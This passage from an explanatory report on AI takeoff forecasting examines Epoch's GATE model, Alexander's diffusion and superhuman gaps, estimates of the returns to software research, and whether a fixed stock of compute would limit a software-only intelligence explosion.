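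The comparison with the steam engine explains well why a good design doesn't immediately become an industry, but it applies less well to remote work. Manufacturers had to build each new steam engine, whereas a company can copy improved software to every chip it has. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the physical economy will change gradually than that it will be a long time before AI can do office jobs.

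### The GATE model

In March 2025, a month before Mechanize launched, Epoch published a model of AI's effect on the whole world economy, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three steps:

1. Society invests part of its output in chips, chip factories and data centres, and in research that makes hardware and software more efficient. This increases effective compute.
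2. Developers use some of the effective compute to train more capable models, which can do more tasks. They use the rest to run "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do.
3. Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources together produce more output, and society invests part of it in the next round.

Users can change the inputs, including the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, and how far a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. Two other inputs determine how automation proceeds:

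share of tasks automated = f + (1 − f) × (1 − log₁₀(T ÷ C) ÷ Δ)

Here C is the effective compute used to train the largest model, T is the amount needed to automate all tasks, and f is the share of tasks automated at the start. Δ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the start and full automation. If f is zero and Δ is five, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of all tasks.

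Such a formula makes automation gradual by design and doesn't distinguish AI research from other work. GATE can therefore show what follows if AI spreads steadily through the economy, but it can't test whether AI research will be automated first.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the GATE model, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year, and even under conservative assumptions, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

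Some of the results are hard to believe. With the default settings, the world immediately puts 20% of its output into AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives $25 trillion as the ideal investment for 2025. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the Empiricrafting podcast, highlights a forecast of 23% world growth in 2027. NVIDIA's data-centre sales in autumn 2026 came to less than half a percent of world output. Even several times that, to allow for buildings, power and other companies' chips, would be far below 20%.

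Investment in GATE is so high because the model assumes a single planner who knows what AI will be able to do and acts for everyone's benefit. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of that work, so the planner starts investing years in advance. Real investors don't know whether the AI will work or whether the profits will go to them. GATE has optional settings for both problems, and Epoch advises using the results to understand how investment and automation drive each other, without relying on the exact numbers.

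Lifland disagrees somewhat with both GATE's framework and the numbers people put into it. GATE bases its estimate of the compute needed for full automation on a comparison with the human brain. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he and his colleagues argue that trends in AI benchmark results are now better evidence. But the trend they mainly use comes from software tasks, so it doesn't show how much compute AI would need to do other jobs.

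Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research who reviewed GATE for Epoch, had a more serious objection: he thought its assumptions were equivalent to "ignoring superhuman performance". AI that works much faster or better than people might speed up software research or the construction of chip factories in ways the model leaves out. His median expectation was much more aggressive than GATE's 95th-percentile scenario. Epoch accepts that GATE will probably predict poorly near and after full automation. In the model, once AI can do every human task, there is no reason to train a better one, so training compute falls to zero.

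The paper lists errors in both directions. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make growth faster, but it assumes AI can replace physical workers without robots.

### Shenzhen in the desert

Patel suggested that AI might not need the whole economy. Once it was intelligent enough, its owners could build a manufacturing city like Shenzhen in a desert, full of robot factories that make more robot factories. Growth there could be enormous while restaurants and hardware shops elsewhere carried on as before.

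Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because the hardware would grow along with the software. But he doubted that one city would be enough. Chip manufacturing relies on materials and equipment from all over the world, and the entire supply chain would be very hard to reproduce. AI also needs data. The internet text used to train language models came from the whole economy over about 30 years, and Erdil expected AI companies to gain new kinds of data by putting their systems to work in many places.

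He distinguished the smallest economy that could sustain the loop from the most efficient one. The smallest could be far smaller than the world's, though probably larger than Shenzhen's. But he saw little reason to build it when existing suppliers and markets were available. Some people expect regulation and public opposition to force AI into a separate economy. Erdil thought they relied too much on the examples of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where looser rules would bring benefits but would not double the economy. He expected that some countries would allow AI to spread widely and would pull ahead of others.

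Patel passed on a reply from Kokotajlo, who was more interested in when AI would control more physical power than people do, whether or not it bought its parts from existing companies. Erdil thought the idea of a separate AI economy came from expecting a software-only singularity.

His distinction is useful, but efficiency may not decide the matter, because a government that thinks it is in an arms race might pay much more for a small industrial base it can build quickly. The exchange is also more relevant to factories than to remote jobs. AI could take over bookkeeping without a new manufacturing hub like Shenzhen, provided it had enough chips and could learn the work. But Erdil's point about data still applies, since AI may be able to learn some of what a bookkeeper knows only from companies that let it do their books.

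### Alexander's two gaps

AI might become superhuman before most offices have replaced any workers with it, even if it becomes able to do ordinary jobs first. Alexander gave forecasts for both steps in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*.

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| From then until AI actually does half of them | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
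| From then until AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

He calls the two waits the diffusion gap and the superhuman gap. His median is 10 years for the first and 4 years for the second, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive in most cases before human-level AI has finished spreading. If the gaps were independent, interpolating between his figures would put the chance of this at roughly two in three. But they are probably linked, since AI that improves quickly could also help companies adopt it.

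Alexander based the 10 years on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster, and it can do some of the work of installing itself, such as connecting to a company's systems and training its staff. Regulation could lengthen the gap, but he noted that it had delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years. He based the shorter superhuman gap on chess and Go, where AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

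He argues that superhuman AI will arrive while people still do most office work, as AI 2027 predicts. But he agrees with the Epoch researchers that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will come first, so most ordinary jobs will already be automatable by then. He had thought the Epoch researchers predicted later dates mostly because they expected AI to be adopted slowly, until someone from Epoch told him this was wrong. Erdil's comments in the desert exchange support the correction, because he thought people exaggerated the obstacles to wide deployment.

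### The order so far

By mid-2025, people in many professions were using AI. The AI Futures Project cited surveys in which 62% of programmers used it for coding, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and 79% of legal professionals used AI, up from 19% a year earlier. The surveys measured different things, so they don't show that lawyers used AI more than programmers did. Widespread use also doesn't mean that AI does much of the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

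For software, there was already some evidence of how much work AI did, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said it wrote 30% of the company's code. Since then, AI has clearly advanced further in coding than in other remote work. The best models have become too capable for METR's software tasks to measure. But in November 2026 the best agent still failed on more than half of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and no model that Epoch tested met its standard for an employee.

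This order fits both accounts. Coding is the first step in *AI 2027*, and Mechanize's founders also expected AI to write most code early. Coding is a large part of AI research, but it is also a well-paid ordinary job, so automating it first doesn't show that the rest of AI research will be automated next.

There is little evidence on whether AI research will be automated before the rest of remote work, but it slightly favours the Epoch alumni. Designing new tests of AI requires research judgement, and METR found none of the models' designs useful, even though agents were already completing many freelance projects acceptably. These results are too different to compare directly, but they don't suggest that AI is acquiring research judgement before ordinary remote-work skills.

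Erdil and Barnett expected waves of job automation before any transformation of science, but little of that automation had happened either. In June 2026 the generative AI industry's revenue was about 0.3% of Mechanize's estimate of the world's wages. If work done by AI cost a tenth as much as the same work done by people, that revenue would still cover only about 3% of all paid work.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities. Erdil expects AI to gain some ordinary skills well before full automation. According to Patel's introduction to the November debate, Erdil thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

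## Are the returns to software research high enough for progress to feed on itself?

If AI research were automated, better software would let a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, but the ideas that remain tend to be harder to find. Progress would keep speeding up only if the additional research more than made up for the added difficulty.

Both sides study this question with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research makes an economy more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted it to several kinds of software while they worked at Epoch, and the AI Futures Project's simulation uses a model of the same type.

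### The growth model

In the version for AI, A stands for software efficiency. If new methods let the same chips do twice as much research work, A has doubled. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The equation is

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

where θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how well effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team improves software half as fast, in percentage terms, each time A doubles.

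Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When A doubles, the chips can do twice as much research, so S doubles too. Putting A in place of S makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. Growth accelerates when r is above 1. If effort has been growing steadily for a long time, r is also the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of software written by people.

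Take β = 1 and λ = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. The lengths of the doublings then have a finite sum:

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

If the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight months. If λ is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 2^0.3 times as long as the last, or about 23% longer, so software keeps improving but more and more slowly.

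Software can't become infinitely efficient, so progress can't accelerate forever, but it could still make an enormous jump before reaching the limits. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that a given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs and that signals take time to travel through the hardware. As software approaches these limits, r has to fall to zero. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up from the same research organisation, Forethought, assumes that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI can fully automate its own research. Six orders of magnitude are about 20 doublings, which would take 7.2 months in the example.

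Training time might slow progress sooner. The largest training runs take months, so a company would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

### How much depends on the threshold

The value of r determines whether progress eventually accelerates, but its speed also depends on the individual values of λ and β. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month.

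| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 months |
| 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 6% longer | 13 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 months |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months |

The third row uses values fitted to a chess program, and the last uses Eth and Davidson's assumption that effort adds up perfectly. In the third row, progress slows from the start but still delivers a thousandfold gain in just over a year.

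A fast takeoff therefore doesn't require r to exceed 1. If automated research starts fast enough, AI could improve greatly before the slowdown matters much. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software would then double about 30 times in the first year, which they compare to about five years of progress at the 2025 rate. But if the first doubling took a year, an r slightly above 1 would not produce very fast progress that year. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires very fast progress for about a year, so it depends as much on the initial speed-up from automated researchers as on r.

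### Estimates from chess and other software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency has grown by 30% a year and effort by 20%, r is about 1.5. But this works well only if both have grown steadily for a long time, and the data are rarely good enough to check whether they have.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried more careful statistical methods on five kinds of software. These included the chess program Stockfish; SAT solvers, which look for true and false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions; and linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as a delivery schedule, within given constraints.

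| Software | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Playing strength, converted into an equivalent gain in computing speed | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | About 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute for a given performance, halving every 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Amount of practice needed, halving every 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
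| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Efficiency, doubling every 2 years | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Efficiency, up ninefold in 20 years | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

For comparison, they estimate r at about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole. The returns to research seem much higher in software than in most fields, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

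The chess estimate uses by far the best data, with 255 measurements of progress and daily records of testing, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research, gives it more weight than the other four. Chess also shows that the simple method of dividing one growth rate by the other can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate.

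But even good data about chess may not be strong evidence about AI research, because Stockfish's developers are improving a program for one game. The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of research effort, since running more tests takes computers as well as ideas. And developers may run more tests when improvements are coming easily, which would distort the estimate.

For each of the other four, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point, the average rate of progress. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption, under which r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed this range considerably, but one point can't show whether the equation describes the field. The evidence for SAT solvers, which gave the highest estimate, is particularly thin. It combines another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much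 as better hardware with the usual figure that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

The fitted exponents also give reason for caution. In all four fields, the median estimate of λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. That is implausible if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. The estimate of r can still be reasonable, because the data constrain the ratio of the exponents better than either exponent alone, but the individual values are a poor guide to how sharply progress would accelerate.

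### Language models and the problem of counting research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the method to language models, the closest match to the AI in dispute. When it measured effort by the number of published papers, the median estimate of r was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% range was above 1.

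Papers are a poor measure of effort in this field, because much of the work consists of training models inside companies. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In logarithmic terms, staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year, compute at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1, which means that efficiency roughly tripled each year. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending. Dividing progress by the weighted growth in effort gives

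r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So the estimated r for the same field can be above or below 1 depending on how one counts the research. These estimates also don't account for automated researchers running short of computing power for experiments, which would lower r further.

Neither count includes everything that contributed to language models. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and were inspired by work on computer vision. OpenAI also learns from universities and other companies. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so counting it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. But Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the big companies may be much less useful, because it isn't clear that they would work for the largest models.

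The uncertainty about software progress is just as serious. An Epoch study cited by Eth and Davidson found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. In the OpenAI calculation, r is about 1.4 if the halving time is 5 months and about 0.5 if it is 14 months.

The choice of study can change the answer. Epoch found a halving time of 9 months for computer vision, while OpenAI found 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both periods, using OpenAI's figure in the simple calculation would reduce r from 1.45 to about 0.8.

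This is roughly what Besiroglu meant when he told Patel in April 2025 that the estimates were "a bit ambiguous". He thought that even if research needed only cognitive effort, the evidence didn't settle whether progress would accelerate or merely continue at an exponential rate, and he added that the data were not great. His description was fair, because the medians lean towards acceleration but the best dataset leans the other way, and reasonable choices about measurement can move an estimate across the threshold.

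### What should count as better software?

The simple version of the model assumes that better software lets a company run more AI researchers. Software improvements do this directly only when they reduce the compute needed to run an AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that reducing the compute needed for training makes the researchers more capable but doesn't increase their number. Most of the historical figures are for training, so applying them to the model requires an assumption about how much a more capable researcher contributes.

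The conversion could cut r in half. Developers usually increase a language model's size and training data together. If a new method achieves the same performance with a model half the size, that model takes half as much compute to run and a quarter as much to train, because it also needs half the data. If all progress were of this kind, running efficiency would double half as often as training efficiency, and the estimate of r for computer vision would fall from 1.44 to 0.72.

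Eth and Davidson raise this problem but doubt it is that severe. Some methods reduce the compute needed to run a model without reducing the compute needed to train it. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, the compute needed to run a model halved every 15 months, and the compute needed to train one halved every 16. A company may also gain more from better AI researchers than from extra copies of the old ones, and would then prefer to use more efficient training to build a larger model.

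Eth and Davidson therefore treat the training estimates as a starting point and adjust them upwards. Methods applied after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, could as much as double r. New abilities that don't show up as lower costs could plausibly do the same. They also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The typical kind of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4. They advise particular caution about this estimate.

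Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the number of chips stays fixed, because past researchers had benefited from growing computing power. This range includes both progress that soon slows down and progress that accelerates strongly. The upward adjustments are the weakest part of the estimate, because they add progress from new methods without allowing for faster growth in research effort. Work on fine-tuning and tools started from almost nothing, so effort there may have grown much faster than in the field as a whole, which would mean lower returns.

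### The estimates of 2026

Having many cheap researchers may not help if there is part of the job that none of them can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the standard model overlooks this. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

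Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve quickly for progress to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

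Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli used published measurements of how fast software improves. For capability, the calculation combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of research tasks to estimate how quickly AI is becoming able to do more of those tasks.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
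|---|---|---|
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. Published measurements of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

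The high figure for capability is uncertain because it is based on METR's tidy tasks, and AI may be much slower to acquire the judgement that research also needs. Tadepalli assumes that each percentage gain in AI technology removes the same percentage of the tasks that only people can do, however few are left. If the last tasks are unusually hard, this assumption overstates how quickly people stop being a bottleneck. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new AI.

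Acceleration could in principle begin before AI has automated all of its own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how strong this feedback already is. They calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI's ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain itself. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimated that each point had raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

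If research productivity grew 9% with each point on the index, it would grow about 3.6-fold over 15 points, which is roughly the index's recent annual rise. At 15% a point, it would grow about eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but find that it has been getting stronger.

This is compatible with the estimates of r above 1, because those apply once AI does all the research, while the 9% applies to a time when people still do much of it. The 9% is also rough, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily make research twice as productive. But it is a useful check on claims that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

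### Improvements that work only at large scale

Erdil's more basic objection is that software efficiency may not be a single number. In his April 2025 essay, he wrote that he had worked on several projects to measure it and still thought the concept was poorly understood. The usual method assumes that progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. But he thinks most of the important innovations work only with a great deal of compute.

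Suppose a new design saves no compute on a small model, but cuts the compute needed for a medium-sized model to a third and for a very large one to a tenth. The gain in software efficiency then depends on the size of the model. As a company buys more chips, it moves to larger models, on which the design saves more. Its software therefore seems to improve every year even if nobody has a new idea, and this part of the improvement would stop if the company stopped buying chips. An r estimated from such a period would be too high for a world where the number of chips is fixed.

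Later evidence supports this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares many innovations in training language models. Most of those it tests give small savings in compute that don't depend on scale. Together they reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 compute levels, measured in orders of magnitude. Another 88% comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, which is the basis of today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

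The measured speed of progress therefore depends heavily on the older method used for comparison, and progress looks much faster compared with the LSTM than with an early Transformer. This weakens every estimate of r that relies on a single rate. However, the 88% is uncertain because it requires extrapolating from smaller experiments to larger models. It also covers only the main training of language models, so it leaves out later advances in reinforcement learning and tool use.

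Small models have also improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so this improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that most innovations are useless without enormous amounts of compute. However, GPT-2 is only one target, and an easy one for today's methods.

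*GATE*, the paper on Epoch's model of the world economy, acknowledges that a single multiplier hides differences of scale and that progress may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than it creates new ones. It defends the simplification by arguing that software has clearly contributed a lot to AI's abilities and that major AI companies use the concept in their own planning. These reasons justify using the multiplier to describe past progress, but they don't show that software would keep improving at the same rate after the supply of chips stopped growing.

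Eth and Davidson accept that researchers may have been making easy improvements at each new scale, and that r could be lower when there is no new scale to move to. But they think automated researchers could partly work around this. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers can sometimes use small experiments to predict results at large scale. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning also require relatively little compute.

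A company that had just automated its research would already have a very large stock of chips, so it could use innovations that work only at large scale. It might not yet have found most of the ones available at its current size. Erdil's objection is therefore a better reason to distrust past estimates of r as too high than to think software would soon stop improving. Nobody has a good estimate of how much lower r would be.

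Both sides think a software-only singularity is more likely the earlier AGI arrives. Besiroglu told Patel that if AGI did arrive in 2027, he would consider such a singularity quite likely, because AI would have reached that level without an enormous amount of compute and software must have contributed a lot. Eth and Davidson reason that the sooner AI can automate its own research, the less likely it is that r will already have fallen below 1. Someone could therefore consistently think a software-only singularity is unlikely if AGI arrives in 2045 but likely if it arrives in 2027.

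Erdil's scepticism doesn't depend on a low estimate of r. He gave a software-only singularity a 10% chance, but wrote that the odds would be about even if his objections failed. He objected that measurements of efficiency are misleading, that AI research is hard to automate, and that it needs more compute and data. Tadepalli's 49% is close to Erdil's even odds and comes from a model that leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments.

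## Would a fixed stock of computing power stop a software-only takeoff?

Most estimates of the returns to research include little besides researchers' effort as an input. But AI research also takes chips, because researchers test their ideas by training models. A company that automated its research without buying more chips would gain an enormous number of researchers but no extra computing power for experiments (experimental compute). Erdil gave this as one of his main reasons for doubting a software-only singularity.

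### The case for a compute limit

As evidence, Besiroglu told Patel in April 2025 that software has tended to improve about as fast as hardware. Traditional software became roughly 30% more efficient each year, close to the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips. AI software improved at a similar pace until the era of deep learning, then sped up just as developers began using far more compute. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett estimate that experimental compute and software efficiency in AI both grow three- to fourfold a year.

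Besiroglu also pointed out that new methods tend to come from companies with many chips, and less often from universities. Several of the most important methods were ways of using hardware better. The Transformer let developers use more chips in parallel, flash attention made one of the Transformer's main steps more efficient, and the Chinchilla scaling law showed how to divide a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more data.

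All of this fits a compute limit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chips, because the companies with the most chips also hired many of the best researchers and expanded their staffs over the same years. Finding better ways to use hardware also doesn't necessarily take a lot of it.

Patel objected that companies with less compute had repeatedly beaten companies with more. OpenAI's founders worried in their early emails about how much more compute Google DeepMind had, but OpenAI then overtook DeepMind. Patel thought something similar was happening between Anthropic and OpenAI. Erdil replied that when research needs two inputs, either can be in short supply. A company that wastes its chips on badly chosen projects will lose to a better-run company with fewer chips.

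This explains Patel's examples and is compatible with a compute limit, but it also makes the history of competition between AI companies weak evidence of where that limit lies. In an automated takeoff, the amount of thinking would grow by many factors of ten on the same chips, and no company has tried that.

Erdil accepted that some shortages can be worked around. A country that runs out of aluminium can build aircraft from a heavier metal and burn more fuel. But an army of 100 soldiers won't get far even with excellent generals. Patel brought up King Leonidas, who defended the pass at Thermopylae with a small force but, as Erdil pointed out, lost the battle.

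### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to describe how well one input can stand in for another. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AI supply it. All three start at 1, so a Y of 10 means software improves ten times as fast as it did at the start. The weight α, between 0 and 1, describes how much software progress currently depends on compute, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute.

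If ρ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes and the formula adds them up. If ρ is 0, the formula turns into K^α × L^(1−α), so more labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before. If ρ is negative, there is a limit to how fast progress can go, however much labour is added.

Take equal weights, with α at 0.5, and keep compute fixed at 1. When ρ is −1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ L)

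Ten times as much labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast. As labour grows further, the second term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. With equal weights, the ceiling for any negative ρ is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 2⁵ = 32 when ρ is −0.2.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
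| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They wrote that a value like this would stop a software-only singularity before software became ten times more efficient.

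A negative ρ would make the returns to research, r, almost irrelevant in the long run. More labour can't push progress past the ceiling, while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows down however high r is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips:

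- If ρ is above 0, r has to be above 1, as in the simple model without compute.
- If ρ is exactly 0, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about one third in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which would cut the estimate of r for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.48.
- If ρ is below 0, ideas would have to get easier to find over time. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

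A takeoff could still be dramatic before it reached the ceiling. *AI 2027*'s forecast assumed that people working without AI would need 118 years to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. That would shrink to less than four years if research went 32 times as fast throughout, about 21 years at 5.7 times the speed, and 59 years at twice the speed. The forecast's one-year takeoff depends on research eventually going 2,000 times as fast, which with equal weights requires ρ to be closer to zero than about −0.09. A modest change in ρ can therefore lengthen the takeoff from one year to several years or several decades.

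The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, although the argument usually concentrates on ρ. If companies spend their research money efficiently, α should match the share that goes to compute, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. The ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 then falls from 32 to 1.5⁵, or 7.6. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are already short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. The more this is true, the less they would gain from automated researchers.

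### Asking researchers

Patel suggested asking AI researchers how much they depend on compute. On the podcast, he recalled a survey by Kokotajlo in which researchers said they would still make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. If progress is proportional to compute raised to some power x, then

(1/30)^x = 1/3, so x = ln 3 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.32

With an exponent of 0.32, halving a researcher's compute would slow progress by only 20%. A researcher who worked 30 times as fast on the same chips would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour's worth of work. Each hour's worth would then yield about a third as much progress, so the researcher would make progress about 30 × 1/3 = 10 times as fast.

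But the published figures differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland report a poll that asked about a tenth of the compute, not a thirtieth. The six AI safety researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 60% of their normal speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading AI companies depend more heavily on compute, so they lowered the figure to 40%. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%. This implies an exponent of about 0.45, and a speed-up of roughly 7 for researchers who work 30 times as fast.

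Even a reliable answer to this question wouldn't show whether the speed of progress has a ceiling. Keeping a third of one's progress with a thirtieth of the compute is consistent with an exponent of 0.32 on compute and no ceiling. It is equally consistent with a ρ of −1 and a weight of 7% on compute, in which case progress could never go more than about 14 times as fast.

The poll's respondents also estimated how much ten times as much compute would speed up their work. Their median answer was just 18%, which hints at a ceiling. With a constant exponent, people who would lose 40% of their speed from a tenfold cut should gain 67% from a tenfold increase. A negative ρ would explain why losing compute slows them down a lot while adding more helps only a little. Six people's guesses can't establish that ρ is negative, though, and most safety research probably needs less compute than building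 a leading model.

Erdil's broader objection to such answers was that a researcher who imagines losing most of their own chips would still benefit from the discoveries of colleagues and competitors who had kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole company or industry has 30 times less compute. Besiroglu added that researchers like to present a discovery as the product of an elegant idea, partly to impress reviewers, so they may underrate how much of it came from running experiments.

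Kokotajlo and Lifland included another factor of 3 because there would be 30 times as many researchers, who would also work faster. The extra researchers could design each experiment more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and pursue topics that need little compute. In total, 900 times as much labour would make research about 21 times as fast. With equal weights, the CES function gives this result only if ρ is about −0.06, so the forecast implicitly assumes a much weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing.

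In the AI Futures Project's later model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up software research only about 15-fold, and any further speedup comes from better research taste. The remaining dispute is about how far good judgement can replace experiments, and neither the poll nor the manufacturing data can settle it.

### Evidence from company spending

To find out, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher if chips can easily replace researchers, but only a little more if they need the two in fixed proportions.

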